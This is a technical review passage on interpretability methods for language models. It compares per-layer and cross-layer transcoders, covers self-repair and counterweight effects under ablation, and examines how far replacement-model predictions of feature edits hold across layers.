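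The first layers received more features than expected from their difficulty, such as 13.8 in layer 3, and features from earlier layers partly reconstructed the outputs of the last layers. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both findings to the little penalty an early feature incurs for writing to later layers. A researcher may therefore find few features to edit at the last layer, even though its MLP still writes to the residual stream, because features assigned to earlier layers account for much of its reconstructed output.

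Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The prompts, of which there were 60 according to the text but 45 according to a caption, included memorized passages, handwritten examples and random sentences from the internet. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew roughly evenly with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from features at layers 0 and 1 when they used the cross-layer transcoder.

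Part of this contrast follows from how the graphs assign contributions to layers. An edge from a cross-layer feature includes everything the feature writes at later layers, so a vector that a layer 1 feature adds at layer 20 counts towards layer 1. The result shows where the transcoder reads the information it uses, but not where the model's MLPs produce their output. Different groups trained the two sets of transcoders, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

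### Two explanations of the MIT license

The graphs differ most clearly on the MIT license, a short software license that appears in many code repositories. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The model may have simply memorized the phrase, or it may also use general knowledge of grammar.

The per-layer graph suggests that two groups of late features together raise the probability of "sell" to about 100%. One group promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this reading, the general grammatical circuits stay active and memorization makes a small correction.

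In the cross-layer graph, Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Its important features connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or fire on almost any text. This graph suggests that the model recites the license from memory.

Lange and colleagues tested whether the present-tense features were specific to the license by having a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired where expected on 11 of the first 20 and on none of the other 20. Steering two of the features, at layers 22 and 25, with a factor of −0.7 changed the model's answer from "sell" to "selling". In a license the researchers made up, the same edit shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "licensing".

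These edits are good evidence that the directions affect verb forms in the original model, particularly because they didn't require large steering factors. But they don't show that the MLPs at layers 22 and 25 first compute which verb form to use. A feature there could pass on a result from an earlier layer, and editing it would still change the verb.

The missing feature isn't conclusive evidence either. One reader objected that the cross-layer transcoder may just have failed to learn one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that their theory predicts such omissions, but they call their evidence from real models preliminary. Without knowing the true mechanism, they can't rule out that the model uses a shallow lookup and that the intermediate steps are artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

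Per-layer transcoders can learn mechanisms that the original model doesn't have. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The model handles each coordinate independently, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on varied data learned the same method. When about 5% of the training data repeated one point with three coordinates equal to 1, the transcoder also learned a feature that detected that point and produced all three outputs at once.

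The false feature saves activations by replacing three features with one. Olah found that repetition and sparsity pressure together determine whether it forms, although he describes the work as very preliminary. The MIT license also appears many times in ordinary training data, so a transcoder could memorize it whether or not the language model does. Such memorization could help explain the cross-layer graph, but it also means per-layer graphs aren't a reliable ground truth.

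### Why shorter paths raise the replacement score

Researchers who prefer cross-layer transcoders can cite their higher replacement scores, such as 0.61 against 0.37 in Ameisen and colleagues' example. A graph with less unexplained influence gives researchers more to examine and test.

On the same prompt, however, the completeness scores are almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Completeness is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. It covers single steps, whereas the replacement score covers whole paths.

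Path length could explain most of the gap. If each step retains 80% of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps retains $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps retains $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. These are close to the reported replacement scores, although the calculation is rough and the path lengths come from a different prompt. Shorter paths can therefore raise a transcoder's replacement score, whether they result from merging duplicate features or from skipping a real step.

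The score also depends on how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer designs on the same 100 prompts:

| How the transcoder limits active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
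| Budget shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Budget shared across layers for each token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU version had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. The version with a shared budget for each token did best on both graph scores, but neither score measures whether a feature is at the right layer.

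### What a linear bypass hides

Skip transcoders can also make a layer's work hard to find, because their linear bypass can carry part of it outside the features. The bypass improves accuracy. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports that replacing an MLP in Pythia-160M with a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder, both with 32 active features. The paper leaves a closer analysis of the bypass to future work and includes no circuit experiments.

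Suppose the MLP at layer 5 reads a Copenhagen signal from the residual stream and adds half of it back, amplifying the signal. A plain transcoder needs features to represent this amplification, which researchers can find and remove. In a skip transcoder, the bypass can amplify the signal without any features. If researchers then remove every feature at layer 5, the amplification remains, and they may wrongly conclude that the layer has no effect on the signal. If the graph treats the bypass as a linear path, it attributes the amplification to the earlier feature that supplied the signal.

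A nonlinear step may look mostly linear. In the Boolean model, $e+f+g+h$ is 0, 1 or 2, and $i$ is 1 only when the sum is 2. The best straight-line fit predicts −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the three sums and explains two-thirds of the variance in $i$ across the 16 inputs. A bypass could therefore reproduce much of layer 1's output without any feature for AND, so a feature edit at that layer would have nothing to remove.

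The distortion is more limited than in a cross-layer transcoder. The bypass stays within one layer and applies the same matrix to everything in the stream, so it can't route a particular early feature around several nonlinear steps.

### Changes to training

Lange and colleagues considered the most promising remedy to be adding up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring their joint length. $N$ equal decoders would then count $N$ times as much as one, instead of $\sqrt{N}$ times. They had not yet tried this, but a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the penalty harder to tune.

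The tanh may be part of the reason. In the earlier numerical example, adding the lengths raises the value inside the tanh from 1 to 2, but the penalty only from 0.76 to 0.96. A second decoder adds 0.20 to the penalty, still much less than the 0.76 a new feature adds. The reader's experiment was informal and measured only the spread of active features, so it doesn't show whether the resulting circuits were more faithful.

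Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a full cross-layer transcoder needs 3,240 decoder matrices, and limiting each feature to five layers would reduce this to about 400. Features could no longer skip most of the model, but could still skip steps within their range. Another option is to penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers, although this could cause the transcoder to learn spurious features for layers that do little.

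The layers a feature writes to may not show which layers it depends on. *fmxcoders* (2026) examined crosscoders, related networks that learn one set of features from several layers at once. Their decoder lengths were spread evenly across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature fired. The paper proposes constraining the weights more so that the learned features depend on several layers.

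Olah tried to match how a layer responds to small changes in its input, as well as its output. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix of these responses, and the training loss gains the term

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Computing it in full would be very expensive, so Olah estimated it by comparing the responses to random input changes. In the absolute-value problem, the extra term removed the false memorized feature, though it left some of the other features slightly distorted.

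Olah doesn't recommend matching an MLP's responses exactly, because a transcoder might do so using features that have large weights but barely fire. Real MLPs also represent many features with overlapping sets of neurons, which adds small responses that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

The same term would detect the shortcut in the Boolean model. When both XORs are true, a small increase in $e$ raises the real layer 1 output by the same amount. A cross-layer transcoder with no active layer 1 features predicts no response, even though it reconstructs the output perfectly. Olah tested the method only on the one-layer absolute-value problem.

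## Whether compensation is a response to the edit or a fixed opposition

An edit can have less effect than expected because later components change what they do, or because they were opposing the edited signal all along. Rushing and Nanda describe self-repair as later components changing their behaviour, and doubt that it has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a single explanation, in which some later components always oppose a signal by a fixed proportion. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation.

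In both accounts, later components write something different after an edit. The model's weights stay the same, so each component still applies the same function to its input. The accounts differ on the shape of that function. A counterweight is already active on the unedited prompt and responds to any change in the signal, however small, while a dormant backup writes nothing until the signal falls below some level.

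Whether compensation is fixed or a response to the edit affects how accurately ablation measures a feature's contribution. If other components cancel half of the feature's signal in every run, its net contribution is half its direct effect, and ablation measures this correctly. If other components replace half of the signal only after the edit, the feature contributed the full amount on the unedited prompt, and ablation understates its contribution.

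### A scale for the size of an edit

Ahmad and colleagues place every edit on one scale, the dose $\lambda$. They start from two prompts that differ in a single respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Suppose a unit has activation $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the unit to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

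$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where its value is the same for both prompts, and a dose of −1 sets it to its partner's value. Doses below −1 overshoot that value.

For example, suppose a neuron fires at 6 on a true statement and at 2 on the false version. On the true statement, setting it to the midpoint, 4, is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2, the full swap, is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint. On the false statement, the same zero ablation is a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it.

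Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference prompts are balanced. On a single pair, the dose can be far from 0 because the formula divides by the contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the prompt that supplies the new value. Another true statement gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, while a false one gives a dose near −1.

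### The True/False experiment

The researchers asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge whether statements, such as simple facts about people and places, were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one, made by replacing the correct answer with another of the same type. For each model, they kept only the 478 to 598 pairs in which it judged both statements correctly.

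In each model, swapping one or two "core" MLP neurons to their partner values removed 53 to 57% of the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts.

They then looked for units that might respond to the core. A unit here is a neuron, a channel of an attention head or a similar direction computed from the weights, and each writes a fixed vector to the residual stream. They kept units whose vectors strongly promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, in English or other languages. They fixed this selection before running any doses. 81 of the selected units came after the core and could respond to it.

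To measure the contribution $E_r$ of a unit $r$, the researchers edit the core at some dose, then replace $r$'s activation with its value on the partner prompt under the mirror-image core edit. $E_r$ is the resulting drop in the verdict's logit gap, so it is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if the unit opposes that verdict.

### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues propose that this contribution changes in a straight line with the dose:

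$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes through routes other than the core, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A unit with a positive slope is a "relay", which passes the signal on, so its contribution falls when the signal does.

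Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio may not hold for the whole model, because the researchers selected units based on the words those units write. A nonzero slope also doesn't show that a unit's response is linear.

The evidence for a straight line comes from a separate test, in which the researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the units at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

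The weights provide some evidence that the slopes are properties of the network rather than the experiment. Units whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. However, this alignment predicts a unit's contribution on the unedited prompt about equally well.

### Cases A and B on the dose scale

In the toy example, the stream holds $s = 1 + 2M$ at a steering factor of $M$, and a later MLP writes $-0.5s$ in case A and $\max(0,\ 2.5 - s)$ in case B. Suppose that the feature is off on the partner prompt and that nothing else differs between the prompts. The steering factor $M$ and the dose then have a simple relation:

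$$\lambda = 2M - 1$$

Removing the feature is therefore a dose of −1. For each dose, the table gives the MLP's output and then its contribution as Ahmad and colleagues would measure it, which is the difference from its output on the partner prompt.

| Dose | Steering factor | Write, case A | Write, case B | Contribution, case A | Contribution, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
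| +0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In case A, the MLP's write is exactly $-1 - 0.5\lambda$, so it fits the law. In case B, the write stays at 0 until the dose falls to +0.5 and then rises, so no straight line fits it.

Much of this difference does not show up in the measured contributions. In case B, the values at +1, 0 and −1 lie exactly on a line, which misses the values at ±0.5 by 0.25, or about 8% of the range. For the real units, the typical miss at those doses was about 9%. A component with a threshold, like the MLP in case B, could therefore pass this test as a counterweight. Real pairs are less symmetrical than this example, since the core carries only about half of the verdict, but the test still provides only weak evidence against thresholds.

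Case B looks like a counterweight because its MLP already writes 1.5 on the unedited partner prompt. The MLP is inactive on one ordinary prompt and active on another, so whether its opposition existed before the edit depends on which prompts a researcher considers.

### Outside the ordinary range

Ahmad and colleagues limit the law to doses between +1 and −1 because most responses level off beyond full inversion (a dose of −1). Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their fitted lines past that point. The table compares the fitted line with the measured contribution of one neuron in Qwen's last layer, on true statements.

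| Dose | Fitted line | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| −1 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| −3 | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| −5 | 4.03 | 3.95 |
| −7 | 6.35 | 4.08 |

The contribution first rises faster than the line predicts, then levels off near 4. A slope fitted in the ordinary range is therefore unreliable for large edits.

Even within the range, the line is an approximation. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve did better still. But allowing for the curvature typically changes the slope by less than 3%.

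### Evidence beyond one factual task

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name-mover circuit in GPT-2 small, because a single True/False task can't show that it holds in general. They edited two name-mover heads in layer 9 and measured ten heads in the last two layers. Seven had reliable, roughly linear responses, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict.

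Two other heads barely responded, and one had a curved response. Editing the suppressing head together with the name movers made the curve nearly straight, so most of the curvature seems to have come through that head. This test used a different task, model and set of components, but ten heads are too few to show how common such responses are.

Patrawala and colleagues found an opposition between neighbouring layers on ordinary text that is also roughly proportional to what the earlier layer writes. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, this opposition was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. The counterweights in the True/False task are not limited to neighbouring layers and can be many layers after the core.

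Other work suggests that the proportion isn't always fixed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This interaction is zero if everything after the component responds linearly, but in GPT-2's name-mover circuit it was nonzero and grew roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. A response can be linear on each prompt with a slope that differs between prompts, so a slope measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

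### Backups that appear after removal

The backup name movers' direct contribution roughly triples when the main name movers are gone, which seems to contradict fixed opposition. But Gong and colleagues found that this contribution grows gradually as they remove more of the main heads, and either a counterweight or a gradual backup could produce that pattern.

A head can support the right answer while partly offsetting another head. Suppose a main head contributes 2 toward the right answer, and a backup contributes 1.5 minus half the main head's contribution, which is 0.5. Removing the main head lowers the total by only 1, because the backup's contribution rises to 1.5. Removing only the backup lowers the total by 0.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.5, about 1.7 times the sum of the separate effects. The backup in this example is active before anything is removed, so the ratio of 1.9 for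 the real heads doesn't show on its own that a dormant component switches on.

Five of the seven backup name movers that Ahmad and colleagues tested fit the law, but the slopes are shallow. Even a dose of −1 would raise the combined contribution of all seven by only about 0.64, whereas Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11. The comparison is rough because Gong and colleagues removed a third name mover and used a different kind of ablation and a different measure. Part of the gap could also come from responses that the law doesn't describe.

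Gong and colleagues' construction of a perfectly dormant backup shows that one is possible, but not that models contain one. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their law wouldn't cover such a backup, and they don't rule it out. The evidence therefore supports fixed opposition as a common cause of apparent repair, but not as the only one.

### How the ablation value changes the results

If different ablation values amount to different doses, they should sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same component. Several studies have found such differences, but their results don't confirm the dose law itself.

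Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two ways of testing an attention head. One replaces the head's output on the original prompt with its output on an altered prompt, and the other restores its original output while the model runs on the altered prompt. For the name-mover task in GPT-2 small, the two tests' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.51 when the altered prompt differed more, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

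The ablation value matters even more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything outside it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the share of predictions that survived this test varied by 30 percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation. When researchers removed the circuit instead, the result varied by only 7 points. Zero ablation favoured the circuit most because it also deletes components that oppose the answer, which can raise the answer's logit above its value in the intact model.

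In an extreme case from *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits worked when researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt. When they used average values instead, two circuits for the same task scored 0.00, while a circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on the inputs they came from than on other inputs under resample ablation. This advantage was not significant under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it vanished or reversed in some models.

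*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components, not a neutral one. This is less of a problem for transcoder features. Each is off on most tokens, so setting one to zero puts it in an ordinary state. Setting a whole group to zero, however, may create a combination that no prompt produces.

### Steering factors of 0, −1 and −5

For a feature that is off on the partner prompt, steering factors of 0, −1 and −5 correspond to doses of −1, −3 and −11. The largest overshoot Ahmad and colleagues tested was a dose of −7, which corresponds to a factor of −3. They tested neurons, attention heads and directions computed from the weights, but not transcoder features, so applying their results to feature edits is an extrapolation.

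The table shows how the logit in the toy example would change under each account. In one, the later MLP keeps responding without limit, and in the other, its output stops changing once the feature reaches zero.

| Steering factor | Counterweight, no limit | Counterweight, limited | Backup, no limit | Backup, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
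| −5 | −6.0 | −11.0 | −0.5 | −10.5 |

Multiplying the feature's activation by 0 keeps it within its ordinary range. If the later component is a counterweight, which opposes the feature even without an edit, the small drop in the logit is the feature's net contribution in normal use. If it is a backup, which compensates in response to the edit, the drop is the part of the edit's effect that the backup did not offset.

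A factor of −1 takes the feature outside its ordinary range, where the later component may stop responding in proportion to the edit. The effect would then grow faster than the edit. With the limited counterweight in the table, the drop is three times as large at −1 as at 0, although the edit is only twice as large. This may be how negative factors overcome the opposition of later layers.

At a factor of −5, the limited counterweight and the limited backup give almost the same result, because the feature's direct effect is much larger than anything the later MLP writes. A large change in the output at this factor is therefore little evidence about how later layers treat the feature in normal use. Small edits, at factors just below 1, are more informative because only the counterweight responds to them.

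## How far predictions hold beyond the edited layers

A traced circuit can predict how an edit changes the output only if the replacement model responds to the edit as the original model does, whether later layers oppose the edit or repair it. Over a few layers, good evidence supports this match, such as the correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects. But the output is often ten or more layers after the edited feature. Successful case studies suggest that predictions still hold at that distance, although a more direct measurement, from the same paper as many of those studies, suggests that the two models increasingly diverge.

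### The same edit in two models

Ameisen and colleagues made identical perturbations in their 18-layer research model and its local replacement model. The two models match exactly without an edit, so any disagreement comes from how they respond to the perturbation. At each later layer $l$, the researchers subtracted the normal run's activations from the perturbed run's, which gave a real change $\Delta_l$ in the original model and a predicted change $\hat\Delta_l$ in the replacement model. They compared the two changes using cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, and mean squared error, which also depends on their sizes.

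Ameisen and colleagues perturbed one token position at a time. They added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, added a random direction, or changed a feature in an earlier layer. The encoder vector is the direction a feature reads, so the replacement model is unusually sensitive to it. A random direction may lie mostly in dimensions that the model barely uses. They consider changes to earlier features the most realistic of the three.

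Two parts of the design make the two models more likely to agree. The researchers held attention patterns fixed in both models, so no mismatch could come from attention. They also let the replacement model switch on features that were off on the original prompt. A published graph leaves those features out, so someone predicting from the graph has less information than the replacement model had in this test.

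### Agreement after one layer and after several

One layer after the perturbation, cosine similarity was about 0.8 and normalized squared error about 0.4. That similarity is at the top of the range for the largest cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features, which had cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 at that distance across different layers and kinds of perturbation.

The two measures are related. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity and $r$ the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one. The squared error, relative to the squared length of the real change, is then

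$$\frac{\|\hat\Delta - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this gives 0.4. The reported averages are therefore consistent with a replacement model that gets the size of the change about right and errs mainly in its direction. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so 0.4 is a real improvement, but it's a large error for one layer.

Some of the agreement may also be automatic. If the compared activations are states of the residual stream, both models carry the original perturbation forward unchanged. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and each model's layer adds a response of length 0.75, with the perturbation and the two responses all at right angles. The cosine similarity between the two sums of perturbation and response is $1/(1 + 0.75^2) = 0.64$, even though the similarity between the responses alone is 0.

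The discrepancies compound over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that the direction of the predicted change gets gradually worse, while its size can become wildly wrong. If, for example, the cosine fell to 0.6 and the predicted change were three times too long, the error would be $1 + 9 - 3.6 = 6.4$, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

For a small edit and a per-layer transcoder, the way errors accumulate has a simple form. Let $J_l$ be the matrix that describes how layer $l$ of the real model responds to small changes in its input, and $\hat J_l$ the matching matrix for the replacement model. Then

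$$\hat\Delta_{l+1} - \Delta_{l+1} = (I + \hat J_l)(\hat\Delta_l - \Delta_l) + (\hat J_l - J_l)\,\Delta_l$$

The first term carries the existing error forward and may amplify it. The second term adds a new error wherever the replacement layer responds differently from the real one. So the total error could grow with distance even if every layer were equally accurate.

#### Larger dictionaries

Using a larger transcoder doesn't make these predictions more accurate. In the 18-layer model, reconstruction error fell as the number of features grew, to about 11.5% for the largest transcoder. But the predicted direction of perturbation effects was about equally accurate at every transcoder size, with signs of a slight decline in the largest, and errors in the magnitude of the effects were worse.

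Feature splitting may contribute to this, though the experiment did not test it. As transcoders grow, they tend to replace general features with narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for features that promote that word. No feature was active on all 12. In the largest transcoder, almost half of the relevant features were active on only one prompt. A small edit to the residual stream could move it out of such a narrow feature's range, while the real MLP responds more smoothly.

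#### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

To compare per-layer and cross-layer transcoders fairly, the researchers perturbed features in layer 5 and scaled each perturbation so that it changed layer 6 by the same proportion. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes about as well as cross-layer ones. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest versions their errors then grew slightly faster.

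Ameisen and colleagues suggest that cross-layer transcoders may benefit from shorter paths, since a feature at layer 5 can affect the output of layer 12 without seven further rounds of encoding and decoding. But such a shortcut makes predictions worse if it skips a step that the real model performs, as in the Boolean model of Lange and colleagues.

### Why the responses diverge

#### Error terms stay constant

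Error nodes stay fixed under an edit, so the replacement model omits any change $\Delta e$ in a layer's error term. For a given change in input, $\Delta e$ is exactly the new error that the layer introduces.

Evidence from sparse autoencoders suggests that error terms carry information that later features need, rather than noise that later layers ignore. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes a circuit in Gemma-2 2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. Removing the error terms destroyed the circuit's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers fully repaired it. Transcoders have different errors from sparse autoencoders, but if those errors also carry such information, an edit that changes them will also change later features in ways the replacement model can't reproduce.

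#### Normalization stays fixed

Fixed normalization could explain why predicted changes are less accurate in size than in direction. When an edit increases the norm of the residual stream, the real model's normalization factor grows, which dampens the edit's effect. The replacement model keeps this factor fixed, so it doesn't dampen large edits. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is a major reason for the errors in size.

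A simple case supports the predictions. Suppose the stream has length 10, the model normalizes it to length 1, and an edit adds a perpendicular vector. The table shows how much the normalized stream changes.

| Length of edit | Real change | Change with fixed factor | Predicted size / real size | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
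| 10 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 2.57 | 0.81 |

Predictions for small edits are almost unaffected. For the largest edits, the predicted change is more than two and a half times too long, though its direction is still roughly right. The next layer takes this oversized change as input and may produce an oversized output, which feeds into the layer after it.

#### Inactive features can switch on

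After an edit, the replacement model can activate features that were previously inactive, but only if its transcoder has learned them and they cross their activation thresholds when the original model performs the corresponding computation.

Some features missing from an attribution graph matter because something keeps them inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people suppress "can't answer" features. They found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, and looking at features active on either prompt. They also propose ablating features one at a time to see which inactive features switch on. This would be particularly useful here because such features could change the effect of a single-layer edit.

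### Effects that work by changing attention

An edit can also change the output by altering where a head attends. Before the softmax, a head's attention score between two positions is

$$s = x_q^T\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the stream at the position doing the attending (the query), $x_k$ is the stream at the position it may attend to (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Adding $\delta$ to the stream at the key position changes the score by $x_q^T W_{QK}\,\delta$. If researchers hold the pattern fixed, this change has no effect.

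Suppose a head attends to two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Information from the first token adds 4 to a logit at full weight, and information from the second adds nothing, so the head contributes 3.52. An edit then lowers the first score to 0 without changing the information the head carries from either token. The weights become 0.5 each, and the contribution falls to 2. The edit has lowered the logit by 1.52, but an experiment that held attention fixed would find no effect.

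Fixing attention in both models removes the effect of an edit that works by changing attention, so the models agree even when the edit would have a large effect in an ordinary run. The agreement of about 0.8 after one layer therefore doesn't measure how well the replacement model predicts an edit's effects on attention.

For some prompts, edits change the output mainly by changing where the model attends. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The attribution graph traces "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that mark an answer as correct. Activating them on option C made the model answer "C", but the answer didn't change when attention was frozen. A researcher who tested these features only with frozen attention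 might conclude that they have no role.

The same limitation may affect the acronym example. The word "National" has little influence on "DAG" in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

### Tracing attention back to features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend attribution graphs to explain why heads attend where they do. They write the stream at each position as a sum of features, a bias and a residual error. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and vector $v_i$ at the query position, and feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ and vector $v_j$ at the key position, the score becomes

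$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\;v_i^T\,W_{QK}\,v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also measure how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ and target feature $t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^T\,W_{OV}^h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. A researcher can use these contributions to find the heads behind an edge, and the pairs of features to see why they attended there.

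The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, but this makes effects through MLPs nonlinear. They also tried two alternatives that placed features at the outputs of attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

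#### Tests of the attention circuits

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to "Sally" partly because its position carries features for the names of aunts and uncles. They weakened only the effect of these features on the attention scores of selected heads, leaving the information those heads carry unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

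The researchers had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect. They suspect the difference comes from the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. Experiments that freeze attention would miss this compensation, so they could overstate an edit's effect in an ordinary run.

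Another test used a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing features for "opposite" at the query position made the model less likely to answer "grand" and more likely to offer synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives at the key position had a similar but weaker effect.

These experiments show that researchers can predict some changes in attention. They can't yet fully predict how a pattern will change, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores at all the others. A head may attend to "Sally" because its score there is high or because its scores elsewhere are low. The method gives the scores at every position, but researchers still have to work out by hand which other positions matter.

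### What the open-model studies measure

The layer-by-layer figures come from one research model. Researchers can't tell from the scores they usually report for open models whether the same decay occurs there. Lindsey and colleagues compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, mainly by replacement score. That score describes how influence flows on an unedited prompt, so a transcoder could score well and still respond badly to an edit.

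The linear bypass in skip transcoders improved reconstruction on GPT-2 but did not improve the graphs. The researchers suspect that the bypass passes on errors from earlier layers and amplifies their effect. If so, errors may build up across layers in open models too.

They also trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders together to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's, an approach Ameisen and colleagues had suggested for making error nodes less important. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Matching the final output more closely therefore didn't make more of the computation traceable. Neither number measures whether the training improved the response to edits.

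### Why the case studies succeeded anyway

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the decay seems at odds with their successful case studies, and suspect that several factors explain the discrepancy. One likely factor is that the case studies are much less demanding. They mostly check whether a few groups of features change in the expected direction, while the layer-by-layer test scores the whole vector of changes.

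The table gives a rough estimate of how large this difference can be. It lists the chance that a prediction has the right sign, assuming that the predicted and real changes each follow a bell curve centred on zero and that their correlation equals the cosine similarity.

| Cosine similarity | Any predicted change | A strong one (two standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 93% |
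| 0.3 | 60% | 74% |

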